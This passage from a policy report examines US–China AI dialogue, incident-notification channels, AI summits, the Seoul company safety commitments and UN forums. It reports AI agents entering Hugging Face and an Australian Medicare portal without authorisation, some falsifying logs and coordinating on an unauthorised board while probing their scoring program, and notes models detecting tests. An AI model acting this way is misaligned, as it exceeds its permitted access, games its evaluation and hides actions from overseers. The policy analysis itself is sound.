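On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit, that work on a new round of talks had begun. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) quotes him in Chinese translation as adding that the two governments were building a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. The translated sentence about the new round could mean that it had started or only that officials were preparing it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, takes it to mean that they were preparing it and gives 27 November as the date of the session.

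No account from either government of a meeting that day had come to light by 4 December. The date, just after Thanksgiving, would have been awkward for the American delegation. The silence is also unusual for these negotiators. A working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Xinhua also reported the September session on AI within a day.

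A postponement therefore seems more likely than a secret session, though neither government has announced a postponement. Officials may also have talked about AI around the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, where VOA had expected the next round, and may count this as the session. If they don't, China has missed a date it published itself. The delay may be only a few weeks. UDN describes the September understanding as a promise to meet in the fourth quarter, which would give the two governments until the end of December.

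Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. They could use the meeting to announce a date or the details of the incident channel, both of which are overdue.

### What an incident channel needs

Some of the domestic reporting rules that Triolo wants already exist, but they serve other purposes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. Two months later, China's internet regulator brought into force rules that give network operators one to four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident.

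If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese platform, the platform might have to report it to the Chinese government the same afternoon. The developer would have two weeks to report it to the California government, and only if the incident met the fairly high threshold in California's law. That law would not require the developer to tell the US federal government.

A reporting duty is harder to apply to open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers has logs of what its agents did, even if it doesn't read them promptly, whereas one that has published its weights may not know who is running the model or why. The duty would therefore have to cover operators of agents as well as developers. Because many Chinese developers publish their models, a duty on developers alone would probably produce more American notices than Chinese ones, and the US government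 would soon object.

The governments also need a threshold for notification, and the experts who spoke to VOA suggest different ones. Triolo would expect a notice when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In New York, Bessent spoke of an incident that could affect national security. An agent that quietly copied a database would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Whether it met Bessent's would depend on whose data it was.

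The Chinese security researcher Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. This could make it easier to choose a threshold, because a low one would no longer require alerting a minister to every intrusion. The following is one possible scheme, with invented examples and times.

| Level | Example | Who makes contact | First message |
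|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent enters a foreign system and does no known damage | Technical offices | Within three days |
| 2 | An agent disrupts a hospital or power company | Technical offices, with ministries informed | Within an hour |
| 3 | An agent reaches military command systems | Leaders' offices | Immediately |

The top level follows Sisson's advice on nuclear command systems. At the other levels, a leader would mostly hinder the work. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who might work in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. These staff would need to reach the company's engineers at night, because those engineers are the people who can stop an agent that is still running.

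A first message could state only when the intrusion began, which internet addresses it came from, whether the agent is still active and what the victim should disconnect. It need not name the model or explain how the agent escaped. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and Chris McGuire's account of the rivalry suggests why. He thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, so its engineers would closely study any description of an American model's abilities. Neither country could verify that the other used a notice only for defence.

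Finally, the recipient has to reply. Without an agreed time for acknowledging a message, the sender cannot tell whether silence is deliberate or the desk is unstaffed. The two offices could agree, at almost no expense, to acknowledge messages within an hour and to exchange a test message every month.

### If the agents had attacked a Chinese platform

The attack on Hugging Face shows how such a channel might have worked. It took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files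 on an unauthorised board. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the program scoring them worked.

Suppose the target had been ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese platform for sharing models. Washington could not have sent a notice for the first nine days, because the only company that could have known what had happened had not yet worked it out. If Beijing had asked on 16 July whether an American AI system was responsible, an American official could have honestly replied that nobody knew of one, but the same answer would have been wrong on 20 July.

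Chinese investigators would meanwhile have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from another country and falsifying logs. They could reasonably have suspected an intelligence service. The American reply would have made matters worse once the truth came out, unless it had been worded as "we have asked the companies and are waiting".

So the two governments would need to use the channel for questions as well as warnings, and each would have to pass the questions on to its companies. A description of the attack, sent to every American laboratory on 16 July, might have led OpenAI to look at its own safety exercise a few days sooner. But China would have had to describe what it had found to the country it suspected, and its security services might well have refused.

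The September texts do not require notices, so none would have been due on 20 July. Triolo's threshold would clearly have required one. Chan's probably would not have, because the agents did not shut down anything comparable to a hospital. Under Bessent's, American officials could have decided that a break-in at a commercial website was unrelated to national security, though Chinese officials would probably have disagreed.

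### The Medicare portal

The Australian case took longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI found out sometime in August, so discovery took between 44 and 74 days, and passing the news on took another 10 to 40. An instant hotline would have made almost no difference to either delay. A law requiring companies to tell their government within three days could have removed most of the second delay. Only better monitoring of the agents would have shortened the first, which was longer.

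Australia is an American ally, and nothing suggests that diplomatic hostility caused the delay. If the portal had been Chinese, the company's lawyers would also have worried about sanctions, export rules and what Beijing might do with an admission. A company with those worries would want its own government to contact Beijing, which again requires a domestic office to receive the report.

The portal also matters for the choice of threshold. The agent reached a health system but, as far as is known, did not interrupt anyone's treatment. If only serious physical or economic harm counted, neither of these incidents would clearly have led to a notice, yet they are the two that experts cite to explain why a channel is needed. A threshold based on access would cover both, but it would also produce more trivial messages, perhaps a great many as companies deploy more agents.

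### What Bessent claimed for Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, on CNBC, Bessent described their understanding on military AI inconsistently. According to The Straits Times, he said in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

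These are three different rules. The first would forbid the automatic guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and neither president is likely to have meant that. The second would allow those guns but might forbid a swarm of drones from choosing its own targets in a large attack. The third covers only the launch of an operation, so once a general had ordered it, software could select every target.

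The Chinese account did not support any of them in particular. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This was a proposal from Xi about AI in general. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

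Both accounts could be true. The leaders may have discussed weapons in a private conversation that Chinese officials chose to summarise vaguely. But the claim became stronger as it was repeated. Rediff reported in a headline that humans would "always" keep control in military situations, based on one television interview with Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Bessent called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip. The agreement has no text, no definitions and no means of checking, which makes this about as clear a case of overpromising as the AI talks have produced.

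Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its opponents. He agreed that, without defined rules for what must stay under human control, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The two countries so far lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war, and Liao wants them to work through some.

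The Shenzhen result can reasonably be defended. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, and a spoken principle that covers more than nuclear weapons may be a quick way to begin on the harder subject. Sisson said before the meeting that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Xi's words do not contradict Bessent's. Officials on either side who distrust automated weapons can now quote their own president, and the military memorandum promised in September would be a natural place for a written version of the principle.

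The defence depends on somebody doing so fairly soon. If Beijing never repeats the claim, Chinese officers will have no reason to think it applies to them. If a Chinese unmanned system later attacked without a human decision, Washington would accuse Beijing of breaking its word, and Beijing could reply that it had never published any such promise. The two governments would then be arguing about what was said at the 2026 talks just when they most needed to discuss the attack.

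### Trade officials in charge of AI

An American official told Axios that it made sense for Bessent to lead the talks because he and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, already handle relations with China. Guancha, relaying the report, adds that AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure regard Bessent as pragmatic, and that he had helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the White House. His standing with the companies matters for an incident channel because they will be the first to have information about an incident.

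The arrangement also gives the talks more senior leaders than they had in 2024, and the trade teams meet often. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* describes the New York consultations as the eighth round, whereas the Geneva dialogue never had a second. Chinese officials who want to talk about chips can at least do so with people who are allowed to discuss trade.

The AI dialogue is vulnerable because everything on the trade track is open to bargaining. The tariff truce runs out in January, and on 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If the consultations break down over tariffs, the AI dialogue has no other forum. A government could also withhold a session on AI, and with it a warning system for hospitals, to gain a concession on soybeans.

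Finance and trade ministries also lack the relevant expertise, since governments employ their AI engineers and experts on military accidents elsewhere. It was strange that the Treasury secretary was discussing limits on weapons while the two defence ministries were separately negotiating their memorandum.

Leaving the dialogue to the trade teams seems defensible, because Bessent and He can settle principles that junior officials could not. Giving them the channel as well seems wrong, because it has to carry warnings even when the two are not speaking. Neither September text specifies which offices will run the channel, so the governments could still assign it to permanent technical offices and leave the political discussions with the trade teams.

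### Chip controls and the next leaders' meeting

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, but Xi still met Trump. Neither side has explained the silence about the November session, though the rule may have contributed to it.

China then objected more strongly. On 1 December its Commerce Ministry complained that the new restrictions were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The ministry also objected to US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Bessent therefore runs both the department that sanctions Chinese AI companies and the American side of the dialogue about AI risks. The ministry that denounced the sanctions also speaks for the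 consultations in which that dialogue takes place.

Some American officials would answer that the export controls and the talks have separate purposes. Bessent told CNBC that an agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips that the United States still lets them buy. If so, relaxing the controls slightly would win less goodwill than it once might have.

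The history of export controls is less encouraging. In December 2024 China restricted exports of several critical minerals to the United States, a step widely seen as retaliation for Biden's chip rules. China has since suspended that ban, but VOA reports that the latest extension of the suspension lasts only two months, until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the trade deal ends at roughly the same time. The same officials who manage the minerals dispute now manage the talks on AI.

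Apart from Bessent's speech, every public step in the dialogue has come within about a week of a meeting between Trump and Xi. The Miami meeting would be their fourth of 2026. That number is unusually high partly because China hosted the Asia-Pacific summit and the United States is hosting the G20, and neither country will host either summit in 2027. The trade truce expires less than four weeks after Miami. If the two leaders let it lapse, the AI dialogue will face its first serious crisis while the incident channel still has no published telephone number.

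## The AI summits and the United Nations dialogue

Two weeks before Biden and Xi met in Woodside, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a joint statement on the dangers of frontier AI at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Similar summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and in July 2026 the United Nations opened a forum of its own. Unlike the official US–China talks, which lapsed for two years, these meetings continued, partly because they moved on to topics other than the dangers of frontier AI.

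### From catastrophic harm to economic benefit

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories promised to study these risks together, support a network of researchers and meet again in 2024, but they did not promise to limit anything. The declaration also recommended "pro-innovation" regulation and help for developing countries, so the economic themes that later dominated were present from the start.

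The next summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, a week after the American and Chinese delegations had met in Geneva. The EU and the leaders of ten countries, including the United States and Britain but not China, signed a declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a biological weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China joined that discussion but did not sign. The promise to develop thresholds was the most specific one governments made at any of the four summits, and the thresholds do not appear in the Paris or New Delhi texts.

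The Paris summit took place in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against heavy regulation. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security.

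All three governments signed again in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration calls secure AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", presenting safety largely as a means to growth. It contains no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). It had the support of 88 countries and organisations when the summit closed, and that number later grew to 91, according to *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* on the Indian site Vikaspedia.

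| Summit | Government text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration and ministers' statement | Signed both | Signed both | Signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |

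It is unclear whether China objected to the thresholds in Seoul or to joining a text that had begun with a small group of countries, mostly US allies. The American record is clearer. The United States supported safety language under Biden, rejected the entire effort in Paris, and rejoined once the text contained no specific commitments.

The summits' official names changed in the same way, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive turn away from "theoretical hazards". Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so at least some of those hazards are no longer theoretical.

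Trump's election explains only part of the change. Each host chose the subject of its summit, and France and India, like many other governments, wanted investment and wider access to AI. When the United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions in early 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A country with few chips and no frontier company may reasonably fear being left out more than a runaway model. But as more of these countries joined the summits, the states that do have frontier companies no longer had to discuss restraining them there. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

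### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul, are the best test of the summit series because they had a deadline. Sixteen developers initially agreed to them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, and four more joined later.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the companies' commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

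Anyone could check the first part of this by looking at the companies' websites on the deadline, but outsiders could not check the last part, because each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. Meta, Amazon and xAI did so in the ten days before the Paris summit, though xAI's was a draft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still counted twelve in a version revised after February 2026. Those without one included the French company Mistral, IBM, Samsung and all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

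Twelve of the 20 companies kept the promise to publish, including all five American developers at the frontier, which Stelling and colleagues list as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. So the companies whose models matter most for severe risk kept the promise more often. But no Chinese company kept it, and China was the one country where Western governments had no other way to find out what developers intended.

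The promise also led to fewer frameworks than the total suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google published one four days before the summit. Seoul therefore accounts for at most nine or ten, depending on whether the approaching summit prompted Google's. Several companies had been free to publish for years but did so in the same fortnight before the deadline, which is good evidence that the promise prompted some of the frameworks.

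### What the frameworks contain

SaferAI, the French non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their work, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent.

These marks look worse than they are, because nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures and the criteria describe an ideal that no AI company was trying to meet. SaferAI also marked only the written frameworks, so a careful company with a thin document would do badly. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The 54 per cent scored by an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion is more telling. It is three times the median, and reaching it would require only measures that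 at least one competitor had already put in writing.

The wording is a bigger problem for verification than the average score. Many of the frameworks say that a company "may consider" pausing, or will act "as appropriate", so there is no definite promise to break, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and none scored above 10 per cent for looking for kinds of danger not already listed.

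An earlier set of voluntary promises, which 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, had uneven results too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, an average score of 74 per cent, and the other ten companies 41 per cent. This suggests that leading developers, which journalists and regulators watch most closely, tend to keep more of their promises. It doesn't show that companies took the White House more seriously than Seoul, because the scales are different.

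*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how an outside reviewer could check compliance more closely by turning each broad promise into specific checkpoints and inspecting the company's records against them. Anthropic's framework of May 2025 provided for roughly annual reviews of this kind, but they covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. Such reviews require a company to give an outsider access, but they don't require new chips or satellites, so the Seoul commitments are much easier to verify than a limit on training in a rival country.

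### The accusation against Google

The most public dispute over a breach concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made an experimental version available to everyone on 25 March 2025, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities, but it took about three weeks to publish a six-page model card, the document that describes how developers built and tested a model. When Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) appeared in April, Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

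*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word on 29 August. In an open letter organised by PauseAI, they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, checked its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

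The Seoul text doesn't settle who was right. It requires companies to report but gives no date. It exempts information that is too commercially sensitive, and it calls for companies to explain how governments take part in risk assessment "if at all". Google could fairly say that a late report still counts, and the parliamentarians could fairly answer that a safety report is of limited use to people who have been using the model for three weeks. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can first use a model. If the Seoul text had included that definition and a deadline, the two sides would have had much less to argue about.

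The letter led Google to confirm that the British institute had been involved, which it had not done in April, though in the reply that Nolan quotes, Google does not say whether the institute tested the model before or after its release. Other companies had similar lapses and attracted less attention. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model. There was no agreed test of what counts as frontier, so OpenAI could decide this for itself.

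### How the promises weakened

Some companies kept the promise to publish and then changed what they had published. xAI's draft of February 2025 gave specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities and committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version in August dropped both. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose measured hacking ability was above the draft's threshold. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have good reasons for a revision, but that outsiders can't tell whether it improves or weakens the commitments if the company doesn't explain it.

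Anthropic did explain its change, which is the more important one. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally from its framework. This was probably not a breach, because the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they give reasons in public. But a promise to stop only if rivals stop is much weaker than a promise to stop whatever they do, and the Seoul text did not mention rivals. Anthropic, which had the highest score for its written commitments, had concluded that it could not hold back alone. Four months later it was asking for an international system to verify a slowdown.

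Part of the Seoul promise has since become law. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the European Union, developers that sign the official code of practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Lawmakers had other reasons to act, including growing alarm about the technology, and it remains unclear what would count as a violation in California. Still, a document that a dozen companies have already written is much easier to require than one that nobody has seen. The British government called the commitments "a historic first" at the time, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). That fairly described the signatures, but the promise not to build a dangerous model has held up less well than the promise to publish a safety framework.

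### A common account of the risks

Governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned a survey of the science of AI risk, led by Yoshua Bengio, who also convenes the scientists' dialogues on AI safety. The survey, called the *International AI Safety Report*, was published in full in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026. Independent researchers write it, and an advisory panel of experts nominated by about 30 governments comments on drafts. China has taken part. The United States did too at first, but it declined to back the second edition, according to TIME.

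The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about policy can more easily support it. Its second edition still warned that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which is a serious problem for any agreement that relies on tests.

There is some evidence that governments have used the *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2026 Brookings held a private meeting of officials and experts to discuss that summer's summits. Participants said that the international reports' division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appears in Chinese AI law and is shaping how China tracks those risks. California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the report, according to the summary of the meeting. If both accounts are right, China, a rival of the United States, and California, where much of the frontier industry is based, have taken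 concepts from the same document, which would be a real achievement. However, the claim about Chinese law comes from unnamed participants, and sharing a category is much less than agreeing on when an incident is serious enough to report.

### The institutes and their joint tests

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test frontier models around the time of the Bletchley summit. At the summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the British institute that access, Computer Weekly reported, citing Politico. Access has improved since. The American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements are also voluntary, but they are between named parties and are easier to follow up than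 a summit commitment.

In Seoul, the ten leaders and the EU also signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The statement led to an international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

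The institutes have run several joint tests. In one, led by Singapore and published in 2025, they checked whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, breaches of privacy, theft of intellectual property, and attempts to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and then people who knew the language graded them too.

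The safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The human and automated graders disagreed in some cases, so an institute that relied on the automated grades alone would have misjudged how safe the models were. In an earlier exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the result.

A treaty could depend on findings like these. If two governments agreed to ban models above some level of ability and their testers got different scores from the same model, each could in good faith accuse the other of cheating. The institutes are reducing that danger among themselves, but not between the United States and China, because China does not belong to the network. No Chinese institute took part, although two of the ten languages were Mandarin and Cantonese. In February 2025, China presented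 an association of its own research bodies as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. The American institute later tested DeepSeek's models without that association and published a critical report.

The network has survived under the Trump administration, which dislikes the word "safety". The American and British institutes both removed the word from their names in 2025, and the network did the same that December. It now describes its work as measurement and evaluation. Dropping the word probably helped to keep the Americans in the network, and the technical work appears to have changed less than the wording.

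### The United Nations panel and the Geneva dialogue

The summits have always been by invitation. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution set up two bodies in which every country could take part, a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve as individuals rather than for their governments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. In its first report, the panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can manage are doubling in size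 every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

Bengio leads both this panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, so it is not surprising that the two agree on the main risks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had reached it, and a government that distrusts one will probably distrust the other.

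The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 of the 193 member states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired it, had hoped for AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the conference that founded the United Nations in 1945.

The delegations did not agree on any limit, and their prepared statements were far apart even on principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in international human rights law. Neither Japan's statement nor the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, mentioned human rights. An EJIL: Talk! article found little in any of the statements about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace. The recurring theme was universal access to the technology, which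 the article considers the most likely subject for commitments.

Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Dialogue itself had called for such a system, but it quotes only UN officials and mentions no text that the delegations adopted. Participants in the Brookings meeting judged Geneva more favorably than the record might suggest, and several called it a glass half full. More than one thought it was the first real chance for poorer countries to influence the rules, though others found the discussion abstract.

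The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, so it excludes the question of which military decisions need a human. The Security Council can discuss military questions like this one. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed it on the risks of AI in September 2026, the same week that Trump and Xi met in Washington. Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it could never impose a limit on training that either opposed.

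### Why China prefers the United Nations and the United States does not

A reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry on 28 September whether the new dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the US but wanted the UN to be the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position at the Geneva talks in 2024.

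The argument for the UN talks is one of fairness, since AI will affect every country and only the UN gives every country a seat. Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, said at the Dialogue that developing countries lack the means to assess models, audit their safety and set standards. He said that China was using the UN to help them build that capacity and that open-source models offered them a way forward, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

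This also suits China, whose companies publish many of the open models that such countries would use. China has far more support in the General Assembly than among the countries that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and a forum devoted to access is unlikely to ask Chinese laboratories to slow down. These interests help explain why China makes the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

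China's own conduct is less consistent. In July 2026, days after the Dialogue, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai. It is not obvious why another channel is needed if the UN is the main one. No Western country and few African ones joined, and some participants in the Brookings meeting thought the organization was more about optics than commitments.

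American officials object to a UN role in governing AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American representative said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and competence. The United States still sent a White House adviser to Geneva in July, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

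The objection has some force, but it fits the actual Dialogue poorly. If two countries hold 90 per cent of the largest machines, a majority of the others would be voting on technology they don't build, and many of those governments are not democracies. But the Dialogue is a two-day discussion that binds nobody, and the panel refuses to recommend policies, so neither is close to centralised control. American officials may be thinking of what could follow, such as the proposed UN fund for AI, but they have given up some influence over whether it does. Participants in the Brookings meeting agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum.

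### What changes when more countries join

The large meetings have been better than bilateral talks at producing evidence that many governments will accept. Two rival governments can exchange reports, but each will suspect the other of reporting selectively. A report written by people from dozens of countries is harder to dismiss, even when the United States withholds its support.

They also include the countries where accidents may happen. Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent entered, is not a party to the planned US–China incident channel, so its government would not have received a warning even through a perfect channel. A wider forum could at least discuss how a country with no frontier developer would learn that a foreign agent had entered its hospitals' computer systems. G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents at their June summit, but Australia is not a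 G7 member either.

Delegates speak less candidly in larger meetings. If each of 170 delegations speaks for only three minutes, the speeches take eight and a half hours. A diplomat reading a prepared statement to that audience will not describe how a company from their own country lost control of its AI agents. This is less of a problem in private talks like those between Brookings and Tsinghua.

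Large forums are also slow. UN members committed to the Dialogue in September 2024, and it first met 22 months later. At the panel's rate of doubling every four to seven months, the tasks that AI agents could manage would have grown roughly ninefold to 45-fold in that time. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said on stage in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". She has urged willing governments to protect children from AI without waiting for the rest.

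That advice works for child safety, where a country that acts alone still protects its own children, but not for a cap on training, because most of the willing countries would have nothing to cap. The United States and China would have to agree to any such limit first. Other countries might then help enforce it, particularly the few that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them. Participants in the Brookings meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as incidents involving open-weight models. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies.

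Even that role is uncertain. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly renews the Dialogue's mandate, the panel will still be writing reports for it after its last session.

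## The nuclear test ban talks, 1958 to 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent five years negotiating a ban on nuclear tests while disagreeing about which tests anyone could detect. For nearly three of those years they also stopped testing, without a treaty or inspectors, until the Soviet Union resumed during the talks. People now propose doing both for AI, by negotiating before verification tools exist and by pausing on trust.

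Alarm about radioactive fallout created the demand for a ban. In 1954 debris from an American hydrogen bomb fell on a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. A ban might also slow the arms race, because weapon designers learn from tests. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. President Eisenhower, whose country was about to begin its own series, dismissed the offer as a gimmick, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. But he proposed that scientists from both sides find out whether a ban could be verified.

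### The Conference of Experts

The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Americans, British, Canadians and French formed one delegation, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own. The American team consisted of physicists and seismologists, with three junior diplomats as observers, while the Soviet team included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The two sides still reached an agreement, although analysts blame a similar mismatch for the failure of the 2024 talks on AI.

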